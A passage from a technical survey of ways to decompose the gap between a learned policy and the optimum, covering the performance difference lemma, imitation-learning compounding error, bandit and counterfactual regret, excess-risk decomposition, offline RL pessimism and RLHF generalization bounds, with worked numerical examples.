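The lemma yields two decompositions of the gap between an agent's policy $\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$, depending on which of them supplies the path. The *agent-path form* follows the agent and charges each action for what it gives up if play is optimal from then on:

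$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V^{*}_h(s_h)-Q^{*}_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The *optimal-path form* follows the optimal policy and credits each of its actions with its advantage over the agent's usual behaviour:

$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[A^{\pi}_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

| | Step one | Step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-path form | Going right: 10 − 6 = 4 | Bad action at Y: 6 − 0 = 6 | 10 |
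| Optimal-path form | Going left: 9 − 0 = 9 | Good action at X: 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 |

The two forms use different hybrid policies as the intermediate step between the optimal policy, which scores 10, and the agent, which scores 0. The agent-path form uses a hybrid that acts like the agent first and optimally afterwards. This hybrid scores 6, so the sequence of scores is 10, 6, 0. The optimal-path form uses a hybrid that acts optimally first and like the agent afterwards. This one scores 9, so the sequence is 10, 9, 0.

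### Which form to use

The agent-path form suits a coach reviewing a lost game, who wants to know how much each move lost given the position at the time. Going right lost only 4, because 6 was still available at Y. The optimal-path form suits someone deciding whether to correct one move by an agent that will otherwise behave as before. Making this agent go left gains 9, because even its bad action at X yields 9. Teaching it the good action at X then adds 1.

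Neither form gives the gain from correcting each step alone for both steps. Correcting only step one raises the agent's value from 0 to 9, which matches the optimal-path term for that step. Correcting only step two raises it to 6, which matches the agent-path term for that step. These gains sum to 15, more than the gap, because the two corrections interact.

Adding up the best actions' advantages over the agent's policy in the states the agent visits also gives 15, with 9 at the start and 6 at Y. Kakade and Langford show that this sum is the initial rate of improvement when an agent starts to mix in a better policy, but it isn't a decomposition of the gap. If this agent takes the optimal action with probability $\alpha$ at each step, its value is $15\alpha-5\alpha^2$. That is 1.45 at $\alpha=0.1$, close to a tenth of 15, and 10 at $\alpha=1$.

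The forms also differ in sign. Agent-path losses are never negative because, as *Statistical Foundation of Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Nargund, 2021) points out, no action has a positive advantage over the optimal policy. Optimal-path terms can be negative. For example, suppose the bad action at X gives a reward of −3 instead of 9. Going left then has an advantage of −3 for this agent, and the good action at X has an advantage of 13. These still sum to the gap of 10, but correcting only the first move would make the agent worse off.

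In larger problems, the choice of path determines how much each state contributes to the average possible gain. Suppose an agent visits some state once in 1,000 steps and could gain 10 there by acting differently. That state adds only 0.01 to the average over the agent's own path. If the optimal policy would spend a fifth of its time there, the state adds 2 to the average over the optimal path. An agent can therefore act almost optimally in the states it usually visits and still perform far worse than the optimal policy.

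An agent may not discover the problem by learning from experience alone. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that chooses at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until then it has no evidence that any action is better than another. Kakade and Langford recommend starting the agent from a wide spread of states during training, so that it also learns about states its current policy rarely reaches.

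### Errors that compound

The difference between the two paths is very important in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy an expert. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, uses recorded demonstrations to train the agent to predict the expert's action in each state. Training therefore measures errors on the expert's path, but the agent follows its own path when it acts.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step while it is in familiar states, and each mistake costs one point. If mistakes had no further effects, it would lose 0.1 points on average over 100 steps. But a mistake may take it somewhere no demonstration covers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers the extreme case in which the agent never gets back on track and loses a point at every remaining step. With error rate $\epsilon$, the expected loss is

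$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\approx \tfrac12\,\epsilon H^2$$

when $\epsilon H$ is small. Over 100 steps that is 4.9 points, and over 200 steps it is 18.8, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. This is called *compounding error*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss is at most $\epsilon H^2$ when each step costs at most one point, and there are problems in which it does grow with the square of the horizon.

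The growth depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the agent-path form with the expert in place of the optimal policy. If one wrong action loses at most $u$ points when the expert takes over right afterwards, each term is at most $u$ times the chance of a wrong action, and the gap is at most $uH\epsilon$. With $u=3$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, that is 0.3 points over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the growth is quadratic again.

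In this bound, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the agent itself reaches, which the expert's demonstrations don't measure. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, a method in which the agent acts and the expert then says what it would have done in each state the agent reached. These answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

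More recent theory has weakened the case against behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the chance that the agent departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, instead of its error rate per step. If the agent departs in 2% of episodes and the total reward is always between 0 and 100, it loses at most 2 points on average, whatever happens after the departure. If the task is twice as long and the total can reach 200, it loses at most 4. For a given chance of departure, this bound grows in proportion to the horizon if the maximum total reward does, and stays the same if that maximum is fixed.

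The remaining question is whether longer tasks need more demonstrations to get down to 2%. Foster and colleagues prove that they need not, under these conditions:

- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.
- The agent's policy class contains the expert's policy.
- The agent uses one set of parameters for every step, so each step of a demonstration teaches it about the same rule.
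- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the agent for giving low probability to what the expert did.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss once rewards were scaled to the length of the task.

Without these conditions, the loss can again grow quadratically with the horizon. This happens when the agent has to learn a separate rule for each step, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that questioning the expert during training does not improve the worst case. Quadratic growth is also unavoidable in the worst case if the expert acts at random and every step can earn a reward.

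The policy class may also fail to contain the expert's policy. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Distill or Decide?*, where the expert sees the exact state of a simulated robot and the agent sees only images. They proved that when the robot's movements are partly random, imitation can leave an error that no amount of data removes. In their experiments, imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors.

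The expert's actions may contain errors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that noise replaces some of the expert's actions, and they compare the agent with the noise-free expert. If noise replaces the action at 20% of steps, only about one in 1,000 demonstrations of 31 steps is noise-free. They prove that the number of recorded demonstrations needed for learning can then grow exponentially with the horizon, while an agent that acts for itself and queries the noisy expert along the way needs far fewer examples. They tested this on language models that learn to solve school mathematics problems from a teacher model. Querying the teacher about the student's own attempts worked much better than copying the teacher's recorded answers when the teacher was noisy, but the two approaches were competitive when it was not.

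When a robot chooses continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, its errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even if the physical system is stable (*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, 2025). This happens because an imperfect policy reacts to its own small deviations and amplifies them. Engineers often use action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at once. In the worst case analysed by *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error of a policy that looks only at the current state grows as $2^H$. If the policy fits the demonstrator well over chunks of $k$ actions, the growth is at most about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Over 20 steps with chunks of five, that reduces the factor from about a million to about 1,300. A policy that chooses one action at a time but bases it on an earlier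 state gets the same reduction, so the benefit doesn't require committing to a whole sequence.

### Regret by option

In a bandit problem, choosing an option doesn't affect later payoffs, so the analyst can ignore the order of the choices and group losses by option, as with the newcomer's 12 highway mornings at 5 minutes each. To derive the general identity, let $\mu_a$ be the average payoff of option $a$, $\mu^*$ the highest of these averages, and $\Delta_a=\mu^*-\mu_a$ the gap of option $a$. Each use of option $a$ costs $\Delta_a$ on average. If $a_t$ is the option chosen in round $t$ and $N_a$ is the number of times the agent uses option $a$ in $T$ rounds, then

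$$\text{Regret}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{a_t}\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t=a\}\Big]=\sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a_t=a\}$ equals 1 when the agent chooses option $a$ in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, so its sum over rounds is the number of times the agent chooses $a$.

Suppose a news site shows one of three headlines to each of 10,000 visitors and learns which gets the most clicks.

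| Headline | Click rate | Gap | Expected uses | Regret in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0 | 8,300 | 0 |
| B | 4% | 0.01 | 1,600 | 16 |
| C | 1% | 0.04 | 100 | 4 |

The regret is 20 clicks. Counting the clicks directly gives the same result, because headline A alone would get 500 and the site gets 415 + 64 + 1 = 480.

Most of the loss comes from B, although B is much better than C. The number of trials needed to distinguish an option from the best one is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so an efficient learner uses an option with a quarter of the gap about 16 times as often and loses about four times as much in total from using it. This pattern stops when the gap is tiny. Showing every visitor a headline with a gap of 0.0001 would lose the site at most one click.

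The identity depends on each option having a fixed average payoff. It also describes only where the loss occurred. Dropping B would save 16 clicks if those 1,600 visitors all saw A instead, but less if the learner showed C to some of them.

### Regret at each decision point

Poker combines a sequence of decisions with hidden information and an opponent who also adapts. Game theorists represent such a game as a tree of possible histories. An *information set* is a group of histories that a player cannot tell apart, such as all the deals that give the player the same cards. The player must act the same way throughout an information set.

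Calculating regret directly would mean comparing the player's results with every fixed strategy for the whole game. With only 100 information sets and two actions at each, there are $2^{100}$ such strategies that don't randomize. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), avoid this by calculating a separate regret at each information set. For information set $I$ and action $a$, the *counterfactual regret* after $T$ rounds is

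$$R^T(I,a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(I)\,\big[u_t(I,a)-u_t(I)\big].$$

Here $u_t(I)$ is the player's expected payoff from $I$ under the strategies of round $t$, and $u_t(I,a)$ is the payoff if the player takes action $a$ at $I$ instead. The weight $w_t(I)$ is the probability, given chance and the opponent's strategy, that the game would reach $I$ if the player always chose the actions that lead there.

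That weight excludes the player's own probability of playing toward $I$. Suppose a player checks (passes without betting) 1% of the time, and the opponent then bets 30% of the time. If folding to the bet would gain 2 chips over what the player currently does, the counterfactual regret for folding is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Including the player's own 1% would shrink it to 0.006, and the player would hardly learn how to respond to the bet. Checking might then keep looking bad only because the player responds badly to the bet. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the weighting keeps updates from vanishing at information sets the player rarely reaches. Kakade and Langford address the same difficulty by spreading out the starting states.

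The algorithm, *counterfactual regret minimization*, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If folding has a regret of 6, calling 2 and raising −3, the player folds 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never raises. Let $R^T(I)$ be the largest regret of any action at $I$. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the player's average regret over the whole game satisfies

$$R^T\le\sum_I \max\{R^T(I),0\}.$$

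If every local regret shrinks to zero, so does the total. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) explains that this result relies on perfect recall, which means players never forget what they knew or did earlier. A program that merges situations with different pasts to save memory may lose the guarantee.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the full regret, which can be loose, although *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as decomposing the full regret into local regrets. In the left-or-right example, treated as a game with one player and one round, the local regret is 9 at the start, 1 at X and 6 at Y. These sum to 16, but the agent's regret is only 10. The sum counts both X and Y, although no deterministic strategy visits both.

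Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) derive a more precise relation, called *laminar regret decomposition*, in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*. The calculation starts at the last decision points and works backwards. At each point, it adds each action's value to the regret at the decision points that could follow, then subtracts the agent's own value from the largest sum. In the example, the sum is 9 + 1 = 10 for going left to X and 0 + 6 = 6 for going right to Y. The agent's own value is 0, so its regret at the start is exactly 10.

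Farina and colleagues also derive a simpler bound by adding the local regrets along the path of each alternative strategy and taking the largest total.

| Calculation | Local regrets counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bound by Zinkevich and colleagues | Start 9, X 1, Y 6 | 16 |
| Bound by Farina and colleagues | Start 9, Y 6 | 15 |
| Exact recursion by Farina and colleagues | Start 9, X 1 | 10 |

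The bound of 15 is still too high because it combines the 9 gained by going left with the 6 available only after going right. The exact recursion gives the same 9 and 1 as the optimal-path form, since both compare an action with the agent's own play afterwards. The loose bounds are good enough for a learning algorithm, because driving every local regret to zero works regardless of which ones matter. But they can be misleading for diagnosis, since nearly 40% of the 16 comes from Y, a state that the optimal strategy never visits.

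The laminar method also covers cases that the original theorem does not, such as those where each action must have some minimum probability, or where penalties grow at an increasing rate as a strategy moves away from a safe one. Farina and colleagues use such penalties to let a program exploit a weak opponent while limiting how much it can be exploited itself.

### From low regret to low exploitability

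A strategy's *exploitability* is how much it gives up against the opponent best able to take advantage of it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, low regret for both players limits exploitability.

Suppose two players play a zero-sum game for many rounds. Player 1 wins $v$ per round on average, so player 2 wins $-v$, and their average regrets are $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. By the definition of regret, no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than $v+\epsilon_1$ per round against player 2's play, so none can earn more than that against player 2's average strategy. Likewise, player 2 can earn at most $-v+\epsilon_2$ against player 1's average strategy, so player 1's average strategy always earns at least $v-\epsilon_2$. If both use their average strategies, player 1 can gain at most $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ by switching, and the same is true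 of player 2. When both regrets are below $\epsilon$, neither player can gain more than $2\epsilon$, so the pair of average strategies is called a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium.

The guarantee applies to the programs' average strategies, not their final ones. In matching pennies, a program might play heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. An opponent who noticed the pattern could win every time, but the average strategy is half heads and half tails, which nobody can exploit. The argument also holds only for zero-sum games, because otherwise the players' winnings would not cancel.

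Zinkevich and colleagues applied the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical, which still left more than $10^{12}$ states. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability in the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. These figures don't measure the strategy's exploitability in real poker, where an opponent can use differences between hands that the simplified game removes.

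The general theorem guarantees a much weaker result. It limits regret to the range of possible payoffs, times the player's number of information sets, times $\sqrt{A/T}$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. For a game this size, that bound is still more than 1,000 times the full range of payoffs after two billion rounds, so it doesn't constrain regret in practice. Zinkevich and colleagues report a much tighter bound specific to poker. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero after every round, so an action that did badly early can be chosen again soon after it becomes useful. In 2015, researchers used CFR+ to essentially solve the full game of two-player limit hold'em.

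### Splitting value by reward component

Designers often build a reward from several parts. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train an agent to predict the value of each part separately. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, then $Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_i w_i Q^\pi_i(s,a)$ for any fixed policy, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The gap between two policies splits in the same way. Suppose an optimal policy for landing a spacecraft earns 100 for the landing and loses 20 for fuel, while the agent earns 60 and loses 10. The gap of 80 − 50 = 30 is then 40 for landing minus 10 for fuel, because the agent burns less fuel than the optimal policy. A large component can still have no effect on the agent's decisions if the agent gets that reward whatever it does. MacGlashan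 and colleagues therefore also measure influence, which is how much removing a component would shift the preferred direction of change in the agent's action. In a simulation of a two-legged robot crossing obstacles, the reward for moving forward had the most influence for most of one run. The penalty for falling had the most influence when the robot was about to drop into a pit, and again when it got stuck at an obstacle and stood still instead of risking a fall.

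## Loss from limited models, limited data and incomplete optimization

A trained agent can perform badly because no model of its type could do better, because it had too little data, or because training stopped before it found the best fit. Learning theorists use a decomposition to separate these losses in prediction problems, and a related one covers agents that learn to act from a fixed dataset.

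### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

Research on prediction usually measures loss, so lower is better. The *risk* $R$ of a predictor is its average loss on new cases, and its *empirical risk* is its average loss on the training examples. *Excess risk* is the predictor's risk minus the lowest risk that any predictor could achieve, so it is a suboptimality gap.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split excess risk by telescoping through four predictors:

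- $f^*$ has the lowest risk of all predictors.
- $f_F$ has the lowest risk in the family $F$, the set of predictors that the model can represent.
- $f_n$ has the lowest empirical risk in $F$ on the $n$ training examples.
- $\tilde f_n$ is the predictor that the optimizer returns.

$$R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

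They average each term over the training sets that chance might have produced.

Suppose a kiosk forecasts its daily sales, and the loss is the square of the error. Warm and cold days are equally common, and sales average 60 on warm days and 40 on cold ones, but the model must forecast the same number every day. The best single number is 50, which is 10 away from both averages, so the approximation error is 10² = 100. The number with the lowest loss on a training sample is the sample's average. If half of all samples average 56 and the other half average 44, that number is always 6 away from 50, and the estimation error is 6² = 36. Now suppose training starts from a forecast of 30, moves halfway to the sample average and stops. The forecast is then 43 or 37, and its squared distance from 50 averages (49 + 169)/2 = 109. The optimization error is 109 − 36 = 73, and the excess risk is 100 + 36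 + 73 = 209.

Each term has its own remedy. More training steps would reduce the optimization error of 73, and four times as much data would reduce the estimation error from 36 to 9. A model with separate forecasts for warm and cold days would eliminate the approximation error of 100. But if the sample contains equally many warm and cold days, each forecast would be estimated from half the data, which doubles the estimation error to 72. With full training, the two-forecast model has an excess risk of 72 and the simpler one 136. If sales averaged 55 and 45 instead, the simpler model's excess risk would be 25 + 36 = 61, so it would be the better choice.

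Bottou and Bousquet summarize how the terms typically change:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimization error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model family | Falls | Rises | Varies | Rises |
| More training examples | Unchanged | Falls | Varies | Rises |
| Looser optimization | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that the decomposition does not imply a trade-off between approximation and estimation error, though textbooks often present it as if it did. For example, if noiseless data lie on a parabola, a model that can represent parabolas recovers the curve exactly from three points. A model limited to straight lines has a higher approximation error, and also a higher estimation error because the line it fits depends on which points were sampled.

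### Trade-offs under a fixed compute budget

With a fixed amount of computing time, a developer has to choose between using more examples and optimizing more precisely. Suppose the estimation error is 1,000 divided by the number of examples. The optimization error starts at 1, and each pass through the data cuts it to a quarter. The budget is enough to process a million examples, counting repeats.

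| Examples | Passes | Estimation error | Optimization error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | 0.0100 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.0060 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0625 | 0.0645 |

Five passes over 200,000 examples work better than near-perfect optimization on 100,000. Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem large-scale when computing time is the binding limit, as it is here. In a small-scale problem, the number of examples is the binding limit, so the developer has enough computing time to make the optimization error negligible.

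Separating these losses explains why a poor optimizer can be a good learner. Ordinary gradient descent uses all $n$ examples for each update. It needs roughly $\kappa\ln(1/\rho)$ updates to get within $\rho$ of the lowest empirical risk, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Stochastic gradient descent updates after every example and needs roughly $\nu\kappa^2/\rho$ updates, where $\nu$ reflects the noise in single examples. With a million examples and $\kappa=\nu=10$, ignoring constant factors, ordinary gradient descent processes about 69 million examples to get within 0.001, and the stochastic method processes one million. To get within 0.000001, the figures are 138 million and one billion. But if limited data already cause an estimation error of about 0.001, the extra precision barely reduces the total error. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that stochastic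 methods generalize best under a time limit, although they are the worst optimizers of the four they compare. Their analysis covers models that are linear in their parameters, with a convex loss, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks.

### Do trained systems satisfy their training objective?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the three-way split to argue against the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, their name for the belief that a trained model has the lowest expected loss of any possible function under deployment conditions. They argue that this is almost never true, because limited model capacity, finite data and limited training compute each make one of the three errors positive. A single nonzero error, they say, is enough to refute the assumption.

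They consider estimation error the most serious of the three because it changes what the model learns to optimize. For example, a network trained on ordinary photographs may learn to treat foliage as a sign of insects, and then fail to recognize an insect on an unusual background. More photographs of insects on leaves would not correct this, so collecting more data helps only if the new data resemble the conditions in which the model will be used.

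Approximation error and estimation error are nonnegative. Maier and colleagues state that optimization error is too, but it can be negative because the optimizer minimizes empirical risk, while the term measures a difference in true risk. In a lecture on machine learning, Rosenberg (2018) notes this possibility and adds that the corresponding difference in empirical risk cannot be negative.

In the kiosk example, suppose training starts from last year's average of 46 instead of 30 and again moves halfway to the sample average. The forecast is then 51 or 45, and its squared distance from 50 averages (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The optimization error is 13 − 36 = −23, and the excess risk is 113, compared with 136 for exact minimization. Stopping early helps on average here because last year's figure contains information that the small sample lacks.

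Early stopping is common in practice. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) says that it often lowers the true risk, and that the stopping time plays a role similar to a limit on the size of the model family. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme case. When a model can classify every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, which keeps increasing the loss from its mistakes on new cases. In the setting studied, the excess risk goes to infinity if gradient descent runs to convergence, but approaches zero as the amount of data grows if it stops at a suitable time. The estimation error is then infinite and the optimization error has to cancel it, so neither is useful for diagnosis.

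A negative term also means that a model can satisfy the assumption even when two of the errors aren't zero. Suppose the kiosk's sales average 50 in all weather, the sample averages 54, and training starts at 46 and stops halfway to 54. The forecast is exactly 50, with an estimation error of 16 and an optimization error of −16. Maier and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because estimation and optimization error can't sum to less than zero when the trained model belongs to the family, and an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. But the conclusion is weak, since a model that misses the optimum by one part in a million also violates the assumption. Safety depends on how large the shortfall is and where it occurs. Maier and colleagues' case for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI systems also relies on errors in the objective itself.

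### Learning to act from a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. It chooses actions using estimates that contain errors, so it tends to choose the actions it overestimates. Jin and colleagues' three-term identity for a single choice, such as the commuter's, also applies to a sequence of $H$ steps.

From the data, the agent estimates $\hat Q_h(s,a)$, the total reward it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Let $\hat V_h(s)$ be the average of these estimates over the actions that its policy $\hat\pi$ takes. The *model evaluation error* is

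$$\iota_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\,\big|\,s_h=s,a_h=a\big]-\hat Q_h(s,a),$$

where the expectation uses the true environment. It is positive when the agent's estimate is too low and negative when it is too high. It counts only the mistake made at this step, because it takes the agent's estimate for the next state as given. Jin and colleagues prove that

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a\hat Q_h(s_h,a)\big(\pi^*_h(a|s_h)-\hat\pi_h(a|s_h)\big)\Big]}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

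The spurious correlation term sums errors along the learned policy's trajectory, while the intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error terms use the optimal policy's trajectory.

The decomposition compares both the optimal value and the achieved value with $\hat V_1$, the agent's own forecast of its total reward. The forecast minus the achieved value equals the spurious correlation term, and the optimal value minus the forecast equals the sum of the other two terms. The proofs of both equalities use the argument behind the performance difference lemma. The terms have no guaranteed sign because the forecast need not be the value of any policy.

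In the left-or-right example, the actions have payoffs of 10 and 9 at X, and 6 and 0 at Y. Suppose these payoffs are averages and the agent's estimates are correct, except that a lucky record leads it to estimate 12 for the action worth 0. The agent goes right, takes that action and gets 0 on average, so the gap is 10. The spurious correlation is 12, the intrinsic uncertainty is 0 and the optimization error is 10 − 12 = −2. The whole 12 comes from the misjudged action at Y, because the agent's estimate for going right is accurate given what it believes about Y. The identity of Jin and colleagues therefore shows which estimate was wrong, whereas the agent-path form shows which choices lost value, with a loss of 4 from going right and 6 from the bad action.

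### How a rarely tried action comes to look best

Jin and colleagues illustrate spurious correlation with a bandit problem, in which the agent makes a single choice. Each observed reward is the action's true average reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the sample average for an action tried $N$ times in the dataset has a standard error of $1/\sqrt N$.

Suppose the best action is worth 1 and the dataset contains 100 trials of it, so its estimate is almost certainly close to 1. Ten other actions are worth 0 and have one trial each. Each of these has a 16% chance of getting a higher estimate than the best action, and the chance that at least one does is about 82%. With 100 trials of every action, a worse action would almost never get the highest estimate.

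Suppose one of the ten gave a reward of 1.8 on its only trial, which makes its average the highest of any action. An agent that chooses the action with the highest average picks it and loses 1. The spurious correlation is 1.8 − 0 = 1.8, the intrinsic uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0, and the optimization error is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. All ten estimates are unbiased, so the spurious correlation would average zero if the agent chose its action independently of the errors. But the agent chooses the highest estimate, and the estimates with the fewest trials are the most likely to be far too high.

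Luck can also affect which states follow an action. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical robot that learns from a few human lives in which some people behaved badly and ended well. Good behaviour improves the odds of a good outcome, but the robot may conclude the opposite.

### What pessimism removes and what remains

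The remedy is *pessimism*, subtracting from each estimate a penalty at least as large as its likely error. With a penalty of three standard errors, the best action scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the lucky one 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, so the agent picks the best action. There is at least a 97% chance that all eleven penalties exceed the errors in their estimates.

When it does, no score is higher than the action's true worth. The spurious correlation is then zero or negative and cannot add to the gap. Let $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ be the penalty. The model evaluation error now lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h(s,a)$. Optimization error is never positive for an agent that picks the highest score, so

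$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

This bound includes only the penalties on the optimal policy's path. In the bandit example, the bound is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, no matter how few times the other actions were tried. An agent can therefore outperform the people who produced its data, as long as they sometimes did what the optimal policy would do.

Intrinsic uncertainty remains because the dataset may contain little information about the best action. Suppose an action worth 1 was tried once and happened to return exactly 1, while an action worth 0.5 was tried 100 times. After the penalties they score −2 and about 0.2, so the pessimistic agent picks the second and loses 0.5. A less pessimistic agent would do better here but worse in a case where the single trial was a fluke, and an agent can't tell the two cases apart from the data alone. For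 problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that every algorithm has some problem and dataset on which its expected gap is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the optimal path. The pessimistic algorithm's gap is within a factor of this lower bound, and the factor depends mainly on the number of features and steps.

The guarantee depends on the penalties covering the errors. Deng and colleagues report that pessimism often fails with neural networks because the networks' uncertainty estimates are poor. Their method trains several networks and uses their disagreement as the penalty. It also keeps the agent close to the actions in the dataset early in training, until the uncertainty estimates become more reliable. The method matched the best earlier results on a standard set of tasks and trained about three times faster.

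### When the identity becomes a bound

Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, look for one treatment policy that works across several hospitals, whose patients may respond differently to the same drug. They judge a policy by its value in the worst environment built from mixtures of the hospitals' data-generating processes. Their decomposition has the same three terms as Jin and colleagues', but the terms add up to an upper bound on the gap instead of the gap itself.

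Telescoping step by step can overstate the robust gap because it requires both policies to face the same environment, and different policies may have different worst environments. Suppose the best policy scores 10 at hospital A and 6 at hospital B, while the learned policy scores 3 and 5. Their worst scores are 6 and 3, so the robust gap is 3. At hospital A, where the learned policy does worst, the difference is 7. This is a valid upper bound because the best policy's worst score can't exceed its score at A, but it is more than twice the gap.

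An analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also gives a bound. In RLHF, developers train a language model to produce responses that people rate highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, write $J$ for this objective averaged over all prompts and $J_S$ for its average over the $n$ training prompts. With $\pi^*$ the optimal policy, $\pi_S^*$ the optimum on the training prompts and $\hat\pi$ the trained model, they show that

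$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\underbrace{|J(\pi^*)-J_S(\pi_S^*)|}_{\text{concentration error}}+\underbrace{|J_S(\pi_S^*)-J_S(\hat\pi)|}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{|J_S(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)|}_{\text{generalization error}}.$$

If the four scores are 80, 84, 82 and 75, the signed differences between consecutive scores add up to the exact gap, −4 + 2 + 7 = 5, while the absolute values add up to 4 + 2 + 7 = 13. Concentration error is the difference between the best possible score on all prompts and the best possible score on the training prompts. Generalization error is the difference between the trained model's scores on the training prompts and on all prompts.

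Optimization error in this split is measured on the training score, so it can't be negative, whereas in Bottou and Bousquet's split it can. Two papers using different splits can therefore report optimization errors with opposite signs for the same system. In this split, harm from training too long counts as generalization error. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) gives an exact version for prediction, in which true risk is the lowest empirical risk plus the optimization error on the training data plus the generalization error. For example, if stopping early gives a risk of 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 and training to the minimum gives 5 + 0 + 7 = 12, eliminating the optimization error has made the model worse.

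Li and colleagues need no approximation term because they assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that the policy class contains the optimal policy. They also assume access to the true rewards, so their bound leaves out errors in the reward. Under a further assumption about how well the prompts cover those features, they prove that the gap after $T$ steps with $n$ prompts is of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary gradient ascent and $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$ for the stochastic version, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the prompt term takes four times as many prompts, while halving the step term takes 16 times as many steps for ordinary gradient ascent and 256 times as many for the stochastic version. They tested these rates only in small simulations, and they warn that the linear assumption may miss risks from more complex human preferences.

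### Why bounds on the terms do not rank the causes

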